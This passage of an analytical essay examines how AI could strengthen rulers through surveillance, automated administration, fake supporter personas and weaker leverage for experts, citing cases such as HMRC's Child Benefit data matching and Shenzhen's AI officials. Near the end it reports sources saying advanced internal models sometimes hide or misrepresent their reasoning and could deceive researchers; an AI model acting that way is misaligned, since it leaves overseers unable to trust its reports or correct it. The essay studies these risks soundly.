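Using many personas may also add less than it seems to. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage in spreading a message across many sources when total exposure was the same, although the targets were AI agents, not people.

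Infiltrators can damage a group without persuading anyone, by making it harder for members to agree. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, asked people and AI agents to describe the same abstract shape in random pairs over 40 rounds, and measured how similar their final descriptions were. Compared with all-human groups, agreement rose by 8% when AI agents made up an eighth of the group, but fell by 23% when they made up a third. Agreement recovered when agents made up three-quarters of the group, but in those groups the people were adopting the agents' way of describing things. A political movement might be harder to disrupt, because its members care more about their positions than anyone in the experiment cared about how to describe a shape. Filling a third of a movement with agents would also be difficult if its members met in person.

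A ruler can benefit from impostors even if they fool nobody. Once people know that accounts may be fake, 100,000 messages of support no longer prove that 100,000 supporters exist. Common knowledge becomes harder to create online, and people who want to know whether others will join them have to find out face to face.

### Who gains more

In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page describes a good scenario and a bad one. In the good one, citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims, compare them with past statements and follow public money. Brazilian activists began doing something like this in 2016 with Rosie, software that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which researching political questions with AI improved people's knowledge about as much as ordinary internet searches did. This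 suggests that AI can inform voters, but not that it does so better than existing tools. Informed voters still face Olson's collective action problem if they have to do more than vote.

Page calls the bad scenario a "universal Stasi system", after East Germany's secret police. Towards the end, the Stasi had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, roughly one for every 60. With AI, a government could assign an agent to every citizen at a fraction of the cost. East Germany's government still fell in 1989, so close surveillance does not save a ruler who can't stop a protest once it has begun. But a system that identified the people who would protest first might allow a ruler to prevent the protest from starting.

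Which scenario is closer to the truth depends first on whether people can communicate privately. The first people to act need secrecy most, because there is no crowd yet to protect them. Encrypting messages between phones does not help if people plan a protest with an AI assistant whose provider keeps the conversation and hands it to the police. But a movement that stays hidden can't create common knowledge among strangers. Small groups of friends partly solve this problem. Chwe notes that news travels slowly through such groups, but that their members are more likely to know what the others know. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* raises the concern that AI companions will replace this kind of company, but offers little direct evidence that this is happening.

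People also need to know that the others are human. idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026) reports that Schroeder and colleagues favour verifying users in ways that protect their privacy. Such a check would have to confirm that a user is human without revealing who they are, or a ruler could use it to identify protesters. It would not keep out human informers, on whom the Stasi relied. Software that detects coordinated accounts carries a similar risk. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a swarm from a genuine burst of grassroots activity, so a ruler could use the software to find protests as they form.

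Citizens need AI comparable to the state's more for defence than for organising. An ordinary model can already translate, draft plans and count promises, but citizens need the best one to spot impostors and to protect their phones from a state that has it. Even with equal models, the state would usually have more data to feed into its own, such as camera footage, phone records and bank data. If it can also read people's messages, better AI on both sides would probably help the ruler more, because as people used AI to plan better, they would leave a fuller record of who was involved.

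## How states see and administer their populations

A list of people who planned a protest is useful to a ruler only if his officials can find those people and act against them. States spent centuries building this reach into society, called *infrastructural power*, mostly to collect taxes and raise armies. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes it from *despotic power*, the range of actions a ruler can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Mann imagines a Red Queen who can have anyone beheaded on a whim if the person is at hand, but people who stay out of her sight are fairly safe.

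Roman and Chinese emperors generally had great despotic power, meaning they could act without bargaining with their subjects. But they had little reach, or ability to carry out decisions across their territory. Modern democratic governments have much less despotic power, but they can tax people's income at source, which no state could do before about 1850. Mann thought Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to having both despotic power and reach. Yet neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did, and he suggests that they had given up some reach in exchange for freedom from constraint. If so, bargaining with the people has increased states' reach, and AI might let a ruler gain that reach without bargaining.

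### From a household to a tax bill

Infrastructural power depends on *legibility*, which is how far officials can read and record a population and its activities. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the American political scientist James Scott illustrates the idea with a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. These names work well for locals but not for an ambulance dispatcher, so the state calls the road Route 77. Without such labels, an outsider needs a local guide, who may mislead them.

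In 1427 Florence tried to record the name, age, wealth and land of everyone in its territory. Few Tuscans had surnames, so a registrar might write "Luigi, son of Paulo, son of Giovanni". A third of households in the city gave a second name, but only a tenth did in the countryside, where officials were less present. The census failed, largely because people knew what it was for and stalled. Legibility also has benefits, though. As Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010) points out, a state cannot protect people from bandits or local bosses in a place it cannot see.

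A hypothetical city of 100,000 households illustrates how much work a tax register takes. Each official works 200 days a year. Surveyors visit 10 households a day, clerks match 50 returns a day with deeds and older registers, and assessors settle 25 bills a day. Four percent of households refuse to pay, and each refusal takes a bailiff one day. The last column is a guess at how many officials the city would still need if it used AI.

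| Step | Officials without AI | What AI can do | Officials with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record what each household owns | 50 | Read deeds, letters, scanned forms and aerial photographs | 5 |
| Match the entries with other records | 10 | Recognise one person under several spellings | 1 |
| Decide what each household owes | 20 | Apply the rules and draft the reasons | 1 |
| Make people pay | 20 | Order deductions from bank accounts | 5 |
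| Total | 100 | | 12 |

Older software could already do much of the last three steps once clerks had typed the facts into tables. Current AI adds most at the first step, because it can read material that nobody prepared for a computer. AI does less to make people pay. The city now relies on banks to deduct the money, and it still needs bailiffs for people who keep their money elsewhere.

The saving also depends on how often the system is wrong. If one household in a hundred gets a wrong bill, and each appeal takes an official half a day, the city needs two or three more people. If one in ten does, it needs 25 more people instead, twice as many as the rest of the office. A government can avoid hiring them by making it hard to appeal.

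### Work that no staff could do

Software that replaces tax clerks lets a ruler do existing work with fewer people. Software can also read everyone's messages, a job for which hardly any state could find the staff. If each person sends 50 messages a day and a reader needs ten seconds for each, one full-time reader can cover about 58 people. East Germany had about that many people for each Stasi employee or informant, so its secret police could have read everyone's messages only by giving up all other work. Software that does this job replaces no officials, because none had been hired to do it. It therefore gives the ruler more power over the public without making him less dependent on the officials he already has.

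Easier monitoring can even lead a state to hire more people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraphs spread, politicians could monitor distant officials more closely, and the federal bureaucracy grew. According to the essay, AI could have the same effect by letting regulators make more detailed rules, or it could shrink the bureaucracy by automating compliance.

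Much of what is new comes from combining records that different offices used to keep separately. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. Moscow's metro introduced one of them, Sfera, so that passengers could pay fares by facial recognition. By 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, before any protest had begun.

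Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang use a platform that combines medical, utility and location data with records of second-hand cars. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but investigators found that the platform selects people for detention with fairly simple rules. A ruler can therefore do great harm without the most capable AI models.

Sania and colleagues found features that enable abuse in both democracies and autocracies, and concluded that regime type does not fully explain them. But they left features that restrain abuse for later research, and their cases suggest that these differ between regimes. Officials formally scrapped only one of the systems, Amsterdam's welfare fraud detector, after a series of bias audits. It had wrongly flagged foreign citizens more often than Dutch ones.

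### Child Benefit in Britain, penalties in Shenzhen

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, also pays Child Benefit, which families can lose if they stay abroad long enough. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC compared claims with the Home Office's travel records. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that 15 investigators removed 2,600 claimants who had left the country and stopped £17 million of wrong payments in less than a year. Better information then led the state to hire, as it had in nineteenth-century America, and the government paid for 180 more staff to work on fraud and error in Child Benefit and childcare payments.

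In the first full rollout, in 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries but confirmed only 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible, down from 54% in the pilot, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Some of the travel records were for flights that people had booked but never taken. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions one such case, a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. It reports that HMRC wrongly suspended payments to about 13,700 families, that about 9,600 were ineligible, and that 500 cases remained unresolved.

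HMRC had also dropped a check against payroll records, partly because it had too few experienced staff, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*. The scheme relied on data matching, which is much older than current AI. A more capable system might have made up for the lack of experienced staff, but it could not have detected the seizure from the travel records.

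The families had some protection. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* credits the rollout with £60 million of savings, but criticises HMRC for suspending payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. HMRC improved the process within two to four weeks of problems emerging. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), welcomed the auditors' findings in a letter to a parliamentary committee. HMRC still plans to resume the scheme.

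In February 2025 Futian, a district of the Chinese city of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's models. They cover 240 kinds of administrative work, and the district reports that they cut document review time by 90% and kept errors below 5%, according to Shenzhen Government Online. An official who uploads the record of a case discussion gets a draft penalty within seconds, and tailored documents take minutes instead of five days, Sixth Tone reports. The share of public requests that reach the right department rose from 70% to 95%, according to Human Resources Online. Another Shenzhen district, Longgang, gave a DeepSeek model to more than 20,000 civil servants.

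These figures mostly measure speed, formatting and routing. They do not include the number of cases or how often a penalty was unjustified. They also come from the government that runs the system, whereas auditors and journalists exposed HMRC's mistakes.

Gao Zeng, an official in Futian's digital services bureau, said the tools would assist staff, not replace them, China Daily reported. In March 2026 the district launched a new version, based on the AI agent OpenClaw, which China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes as capable of "autonomous decision-making". While the first version amplified officials' work, the new one will start to substitute for them if they stop checking its decisions.

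### Officials who bend, delay or leak

Even strict rules leave room for judgment. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that officials who deal directly with the public in effect make policy, because they have too little time and money to do everything the rules require. Their room for judgment is called *street-level discretion*. A benefits officer who hears about a seizure at the departure gate can leave that family's file at the bottom of the pile. She can also stall a claimant she dislikes, or take a bribe to approve a false claim. Automating her decisions prevents both mercy and favouritism, but it does not remove discretion from the state. Peterson (2026) points out in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that such reforms can move it to the people who write the rules, define the data and handle exceptions.

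Replacing an agency's human staff with AI makes it easier for a ruler to turn the agency against his opponents. With human staff, he has to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively and give consistent reasons for doing so. Any of them may refuse, work slowly or tell a newspaper.

Officials also lose their discretion if they rubber-stamp what the software recommends. The Israeli military said its analysts verified the targets that its Lavender system recommended in Gaza. But Sania and colleagues report that investigators found the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was male.

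Leaks may outlast the other kinds of resistance, because a technician can copy a whole database in an afternoon, while a clerk could take only a few files. Sania and colleagues drew on leaked screenshots of surveillance software. But a leak usually comes after the harm, whereas an official who delays an order may prevent it.

### When a later ruler inherits the rules

A government that lets AI decide cases needs clear and stable criteria, so that courts and auditors can check the results. Peterson argues that these criteria could help an autocrat who takes office later. They make open abuse easier to catch, but they also allow anyone with inside access to learn what will pass. The autocrat can submit a draft order, see whether the system flags it, and reword it until it passes. Lawyers asked to review the same order 200 times would probably tell someone. If each attempt has a 1% chance of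 producing an order that both passes and does lasting damage, 200 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one.

Leaving out the disguised abuse that would be possible without the system, Peterson's formula for the chance that democracy fails under such a ruler is:

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−ηxs)

Here F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, *x* is how much of the government's work goes through the system, *s* (from 0 to 1) is how far the criteria are standardised, and η is how easily insiders can exploit those criteria. Standardising the criteria lowers F₀ but raises the chance that disguised abuse succeeds.

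Suppose η times *x* is 0.5, and F₀ falls from 60% with no standardisation to 15% with half and zero with full standardisation. The chance of failure then falls from 60% with no standardisation to 34% with half, but rises to 39% with full standardisation. If safeguards halve η, the chance of failure is 25% with half standardisation and 22% with full, so the government no longer has a reason to stop halfway. Such safeguards include limits on who can test drafts, reviewers independent of the officials carrying out the policy, and courts that can quickly reverse harmful orders.

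Peterson also expects a later democratic government to undo only part of a risky system, because rebuilding it would be expensive. The argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges that clear rules might shrink the grey area an autocrat exploits, perhaps enough to cancel the effect.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) is more hopeful about government use of AI. It argues that earlier technologies made governments more capable but harder to understand, while AI could help judges, legislators and the public follow what agencies do. It proposes a dossier on each system that auditors could inspect. This is compatible with Peterson's view, since he wants outsiders to have good records and worries about insiders who can test the criteria at will. Agencies could serve both aims by logging every rejected draft and sending the log to an independent body, though an autocrat would have good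 reason to close that body.

### What frightened people tell a ruler

A ruler with excellent software may still know little about his country if people lie to him. Egorov and Sonin describe a dilemma for dictators who need information. If a dictator lets a free press gather it, his subjects also learn how corrupt or unpopular he is. If he relies on secret services, he has to share power and money with them, and their reports may be unreliable. In December 1989 Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, called a mass meeting that helped bring down his regime.

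An insecure dictator tends to choose loyal but incompetent advisers because a competent one, though more likely to spot a threat, is also more likely to join his enemies when he is vulnerable. According to *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, repression makes losing power worse for him, so he values loyalty even more and makes more mistakes.

AI could help because software has no career to protect and no reason to defect. It can also bypass officials. A governor who exaggerates the harvest in his report cannot easily alter satellite images of the fields or the weight of grain on the trains. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn the concentration of information, a great weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, into a decisive advantage.

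Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, replies that officials will keep falsifying any figures that affect their careers, and that AI trained on those figures will repeat the errors. He relies on *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, in which the political scientist Eddie Yang ran a test using 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a Chinese company's model for rating their political sensitivity. Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially in political crises, because people who fear punishment censor themselves and the data therefore contain few examples of what they might say in a crisis. Adding more censored posts barely improved accuracy, while adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it considerably.

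This last result makes the problem look less serious for current language models. Their training text comes from many countries, so it probably includes a good deal of what people in China avoid saying at home. But it also includes propaganda. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and Claude gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A ruler who asked such a model what people thought of him might therefore get an answer shaped by his own state media.

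To learn what people in one province think this month, a ruler needs their private messages or traces of what they do, such as withdrawing their savings, because foreign archives can't tell him. People can learn to hide these too, but that is harder than keeping quiet in public. AI is therefore likely to help him detect false harvest reports more than false praise. He also may not need to know everything. A reader of Farrell's essay objected that China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949 using ordinary informants and reports from local officials.

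### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Even honest subjects could not tell a ruler everything he needs to know to run their lives well. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners cannot match the price system, which uses knowledge scattered among millions of people. A baker decides how much flour to buy from what she knows about her customers and her unreliable oven. Her purchases affect the price of flour, and farmers respond to that price without having heard of her.

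Scott saw a similar weakness in officials who simplify what they govern. In the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony counted only the timber their rulers could sell, then replaced mixed forests with straight rows of same-age spruce or pine, which were easier to count. Yields were good for nearly a century, but the soil eventually deteriorated and the trees proved vulnerable to disease and storms. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, reads Scott's book on such failures as part of the long argument by Hayek's school against central planning.

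AI weakens part of this argument. Foresters and tax clerks simplified because they could handle only a few facts about each tree or household. Software can handle thousands, and it can record both local names for the road between Durham and Guilford. With enough sensors, a forester could monitor the fungi as well as the timber.

But the baker's knowledge is harder to collect. She may never have told anyone about the oven, and may not know what she would pay for flour until the price rises. People also change their behaviour when officials measure it. France once taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, so peasants built homes with fewer of them, and their health suffered for more than a century. A system that measured a thousand things would give people more ways to reduce their tax bills, though it could also detect more of their tricks.

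How much a ruler's lack of local knowledge matters depends on what he wants. Cato Unbound's *Letters Department* (2010) notes that the planners Scott describes often succeed in reshaping society until they know enough for their own purposes. A ruler who wants a rich country still needs the judgment of workers such as bakers, unless machines bake the bread and sensors record the state of the ovens. A ruler who wants only taxes and obedience needs much less of it. His ignorance will make the country poorer, but he will lose little revenue if most of it comes from machines.

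## Experts and professionals as a check on rulers

Experts have some power over rulers because rulers need their knowledge and can't check it themselves. A ruler who wants only taxes and obedience can ignore what a baker knows about her oven, but he can't ignore an engineer's warning that the dam above his capital is about to burst. AI directly threatens this power because the ruler could ask an AI system whether the engineer is right.

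### The amateur and the trained official

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* that a political master facing trained officials is always like a dilettante facing an expert, whether the master is a king, a parliament or the people voting in a referendum. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Officials protect this advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, and they prefer a badly informed parliament.

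Weber thought a group could be needed and still lack power, as slaves did in economies that ran on their labour. He thought officials were weak if a ruler could easily replace them. Ambitious juniors are always waiting for promotion, and usually only an official with money of his own can risk losing his post. Rulers also set experts against one another in councils, so that no single adviser could push them into a decision. An AI adviser could check experts' advice faster than a council, without competing for anyone's post.

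The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner thought educated people were becoming a class of their own. According to a review of his work in Partisan Review (1980), he treated their knowledge as a kind of capital that entitles its owners to an income. He also thought that engineers and literary intellectuals share a way of arguing that distrusts authority and demands reasons. Other writers doubted that such people could act together, and Andrew Hacker saw salaried managers as having only a minor role. If Gouldner was right, AI could make their knowledge less valuable by making it plentiful. A ruler who could get an engineer's knowledge from AI for a few dollars would also avoid having to give engineers reasons.

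In *The System of Professions*, the American sociologist Andrew Abbott explained how professions defend their work by competing for *jurisdiction*, meaning accepted control over a type of problem. Psychotherapists took over some of the work of the clergy, while lawyers and accountants reached a settlement over work they both claimed. A profession needs abstract knowledge that it can apply to new problems, but it also relies on politics. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) describes how professional bodies use lobbying and publicity campaigns to reserve certain work for their members. Those campaigns could still succeed even after software can do the work.

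### Advice, signatures and strikes

Experts can restrain a ruler by advising against a plan, refusing to certify it, resigning, going on strike or leaking what they know. Licensing makes most of these actions more effective because it keeps out people who might replace the experts.

AI first affects the advice that experts give rulers. Suppose a chief engineer objects to 20 of a ruler's building projects. Ten are dangerous, and he merely dislikes the other ten. A ruler who can't tell them apart has to drop all 20 or risk building dangerous ones. Now suppose the ruler has an AI system that judges four projects in five correctly. It flags eight of the dangerous projects and two of the safe ones, so the ruler goes ahead with the other ten. The engineer has lost most of his power to block projects on false grounds. But two of the ten that go ahead are dangerous, and anyone who can explain which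 two has become very valuable to the ruler. AI can therefore strengthen experts who can judge its output, as long as the ruler wants to know the truth.

Sometimes a ruler wants people to believe something false. If a prisoner dies under torture, the ruler may want a death certificate that gives the cause as heart failure. A doctor who refuses to sign it can embarrass him because people trust doctors. Her refusal would matter just as much if software could identify the true cause every time.

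The law often gives a professional's refusal extra force. Many countries require a qualified person to certify a death, approve a bridge or audit a company's accounts, and courts decide who may testify as an expert. These rights don't require the person to know more than a machine. A notary witnesses a signature no better than anyone else with good eyesight, but a document may be invalid without a notary. Professionals could therefore keep the right to sign long after they had lost their advantage in knowledge. One reason to expect this, given by Freidson (2001) in *Professionalism, the Third Logic*, is that professional institutions are too useful to business and the state for either to discard them.

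A ruler who controls the legislature can change a law that requires licensed engineers to certify work, but he may not have to. If AI does the calculations, one engineer could sign for work that used to take 50, so the ruler would need to find only one who is compliant. A limit on how much one person may certify would make this harder, but it would also eliminate much of the saving from automation.

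Resignations and strikes hurt a ruler less if AI can take over the work. Even software that runs an office badly for two months may be enough, because the strikers may run out of savings by then. Surgeons and nurses would keep more leverage than radiologists, because much of their work is physical. A resignation can also warn the public that something is wrong, even if AI replaces the person who resigned.

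Leaks could become rarer or more damaging. Automation leaves fewer people who know a secret, and software can search their messages for signs of disloyalty. But AI can also help a journalist understand a million technical documents that would once have needed a team of specialists. A ruler could also weaken licensing by letting less qualified staff use AI to do work reserved for licensed professionals. A nurse with a diagnostic system might then replace a doctor who had refused to cooperate.

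### Hard diagnoses and unaided research

AI has already outperformed doctors in tests of diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through simulated cases step by step and orders tests. In 2025 it correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 20% for 21 experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had not been allowed to use textbooks or consult colleagues.

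The study that accompanied Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) partly answered this objection. The AI was right in 83% of the cases, while physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency department cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. Park (2026), in a Korean news report on the study, relays the criticism that these physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better.

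The results suggest that AI could weaken doctors' power as advisers. A ruler could use AI to catch doctors who save healthy young men from conscription by inventing illnesses. But doctors on strike withhold operations and prescriptions as well as diagnoses, and the study did not test how a hospital would manage without doctors.

Research on unaided work comes closer to measuring what would happen in a strike. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) how often AI agents complete its own research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the results for tasks of different lengths were:

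| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

An employer whose researchers had walked out would need agents to finish whole projects. Suppose a project consists of five tasks in a row, and an agent that fails at any of them gets stuck. With a 46% chance of success at each task, the chance of finishing is:

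0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02, or 2%

At 90% per task, it would be 59%. Real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that researchers could keep most of their leverage while agents improved a great deal, and then lose it quickly.

Researchers' own use of AI is harder to interpret. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, and that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development. Heavy use may amplify a skilled researcher's work and make her more valuable, but it also ties her to her employer, because she can't take the computing with her when she resigns. Weber observed that researchers lost control of their "means of production", much as factory workers had, when science came to need expensive institutes.

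### Researchers who automate their own work

AI researchers are scarce and their work is in high demand from governments and companies, so they should have more leverage than most experts. In 2018, researchers and other employees at Google used this leverage to oppose Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which the company was using AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest and a dozen resigned. The Intercept (2018) added to the pressure by revealing that Google expected the contract to grow to $250 million a year, although executives had played it down as worth $9 million.

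Google decided not to renew its Maven contract with the Pentagon and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protest constrained Google more than it constrained the Pentagon, which found other suppliers and was using Maven against targets in Iran by 2026.

A similar protest in 2026 achieved much less. Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and close to 600 employees, later about 1,000, signed an open letter against the deal. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why employees had lost influence. Layoffs had weakened them, and companies hoped AI might replace engineers. After Maven, Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder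 to organise. Rival companies had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon could have turned to them instead.

Staff could still cause trouble for an employer. After OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said the company would renegotiate parts of the contract. It is hard to tell how much of his response was due to staff and how much to customers.

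In November 2026, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to more than two dozen sources cited in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

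The Maven protesters had an easier task than the employees in 2026. They signed their names to one demand, which Google could meet by giving up a small part of its business. The employees in 2026 were questioning their companies' main product and disagreed about the remedy, and Mills does not report that they threatened to strike. The companies' replies show that managers took the danger seriously, but not that staff pressure had changed their plans.

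Some insiders would prefer the companies to keep their strongest models for internal use. This might protect the public from misuse, but it would also give a few executives exclusive access to the best AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe such access as one route to a coup. Staff who persuaded their companies to restrict the models could therefore make their employers more powerful.

Employees who object to a company's plans can resign, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Managers can break up the groups most likely to object. *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that very advanced AI benefits everyone.

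AI researchers are making their own expertise less scarce. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by September 2026, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work. Doctors and engineers might keep their right to sign off on work even after their expertise stopped being scarce, but nobody needs a professional licence to train an AI model, so AI researchers' leverage rests almost entirely on knowledge that few other people have.

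Experts and professionals might keep some influence as judges of what AI produces. But Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning, and one researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". If an AI can deceive experts, they are not much better placed than the ruler to judge it.

This gives researchers a reason to seek lasting rules while companies still need their labor. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the software developer Simon Willison. It asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In Acemoglu's terms, the signatories were trying to turn *de facto* power, which may soon fade, into *de jure* power. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive,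 Dario Amodei, among them, so this was not simply a case of employees opposing their bosses. Executives had their own reason to want a common rule, because each company thought slowing down alone would put it at too great a disadvantage, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains.

### Cheap expertise for ordinary people

Experts also have power over the people they serve, who may be glad to see it shrink. Page argues that AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, which should help laypeople deal with experts. Villagers who suspect that a state-owned factory is poisoning their well could use AI to interpret laboratory results without hiring a chemist. A ruler who no longer depended on his own experts might then face a better-informed public.

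Page adds the condition that each person's AI has to serve that person's interests. He hopes competition and transparency will stop AI companies from slanting what people learn. This might work in a country with many providers, but a ruler who decides which AI systems his subjects may use could make sure none of them mentioned the well.

Earlier hopes of this kind have also gone wrong. In 2005 the internet entrepreneur Marc Andreessen said that a 14-year-old in Romania or Bangalore now had all the information and tools needed to apply knowledge freely. The American economist David Autor (2024) argues that cheap computing instead concentrated decisions and money among highly educated experts, because information is useful only to someone who can make good decisions with it. AI may break this pattern, because it can help people weigh information as well as find it.

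The villagers would still have to get someone to act on what they had learned. The factory's managers could produce an AI analysis that found the water safe, and a judge might listen only to a qualified chemist. If every independent chemist had lost her job or licence, the villagers might have nobody to testify for them, even if they knew what was in their well.

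## How rule comes to be accepted as rightful

If the judge rules against the villagers, they will probably go home and leave the factory standing. They may be afraid of the police, but many people also obey a court because they think it has the right to decide, even when they think its decision is wrong. A ruler needs far less force when his subjects think this way about him.

Legitimacy in this sense is the belief that a ruler has a right to rule, and that belief can be mistaken. A candidate who lost an election may convince a whole country that he won. Whether he has a right to rule is a moral question that a survey of his subjects can't settle.

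### What people believe when they obey

In *Economy and Society* (1922), Max Weber described three types of legitimate rule, based on why people accept it. Under traditional authority, they obey a king or an elder because custom has always given him that place. Under charismatic authority, they obey a prophet or a war hero because they think he has extraordinary gifts. Under legal authority, they obey rules and the offices those rules create, so a driver will stop for a police officer she has never met. Most real governments combine these types. AI fits most easily into legal authority, because people already obey the rule rather than the person applying it, as when the same driver pays a fine from a speed camera.

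The British political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber made legitimacy depend on whatever people happen to think, which would mean that a good publicity campaign could make any ruler legitimate. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) he proposed three tests. The ruler must gain and use power according to established rules. Beliefs that rulers and subjects share must justify those rules. Subjects must have publicly consented, for example by voting or swearing an oath. AI could help a government apply its rules consistently, and it may change what people believe. It cannot consent on their behalf, though AI personas posing as supporters could make it look as if they had consented.

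A government also spends less on enforcement when people obey willingly. Suppose that during a drought it tells a million households to stop watering their gardens, and that dealing with each household that disobeys costs $100. If people respect the government and only 5% disobey, enforcement costs $5 million. If they despise it and 40% disobey, enforcement costs $40 million, so respect saves the government $35 million. If smart meters and automatic fines cut the cost of dealing with each disobedient household to $10, respect saves only $3.5 million, and the government has less reason to earn it by holding fair elections or keeping courts honest.

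Automation saves less where the government needs people to volunteer something, such as a report of a burst pipe. Courts also rely on others to carry out their rulings, and *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* notes that a court with little legitimacy may struggle to enforce its decisions, especially unpopular ones.

### When AI makes or prepares the decision

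Political scientists often ask three things about a government decision: whether citizens had a say, whether the procedure was fair and open, and whether the results were good. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) used these questions to test how 1,205 Germans felt about AI in choosing sites for wind turbines. Some participants read that an AI system had selected the areas, using data that included local acceptance of turbines, while others read that a citizens' council had selected them. In both versions, officials made the final decision.

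Participants thought citizens had slightly less say when AI was involved, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. They rated the procedure and the results about the same with or without AI. Half also read a minister's warning that energy had become a weapon, but the warning made no detectable difference.

The small gap may have little to do with AI. Lünich and colleagues point out that a citizens' council, which ordinary planning seldom includes, gives people an unusually visible role. They also cite a survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions. People may therefore dislike the general idea but accept a particular case in which officials make the final decision. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* cites earlier research by Starke and Lünich, who found that people regard an automated system as illegitimate if it decides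 alone.

A ruler could keep officials to rubber-stamp the software's recommendations, since people might go on accepting decisions they believed someone had checked.

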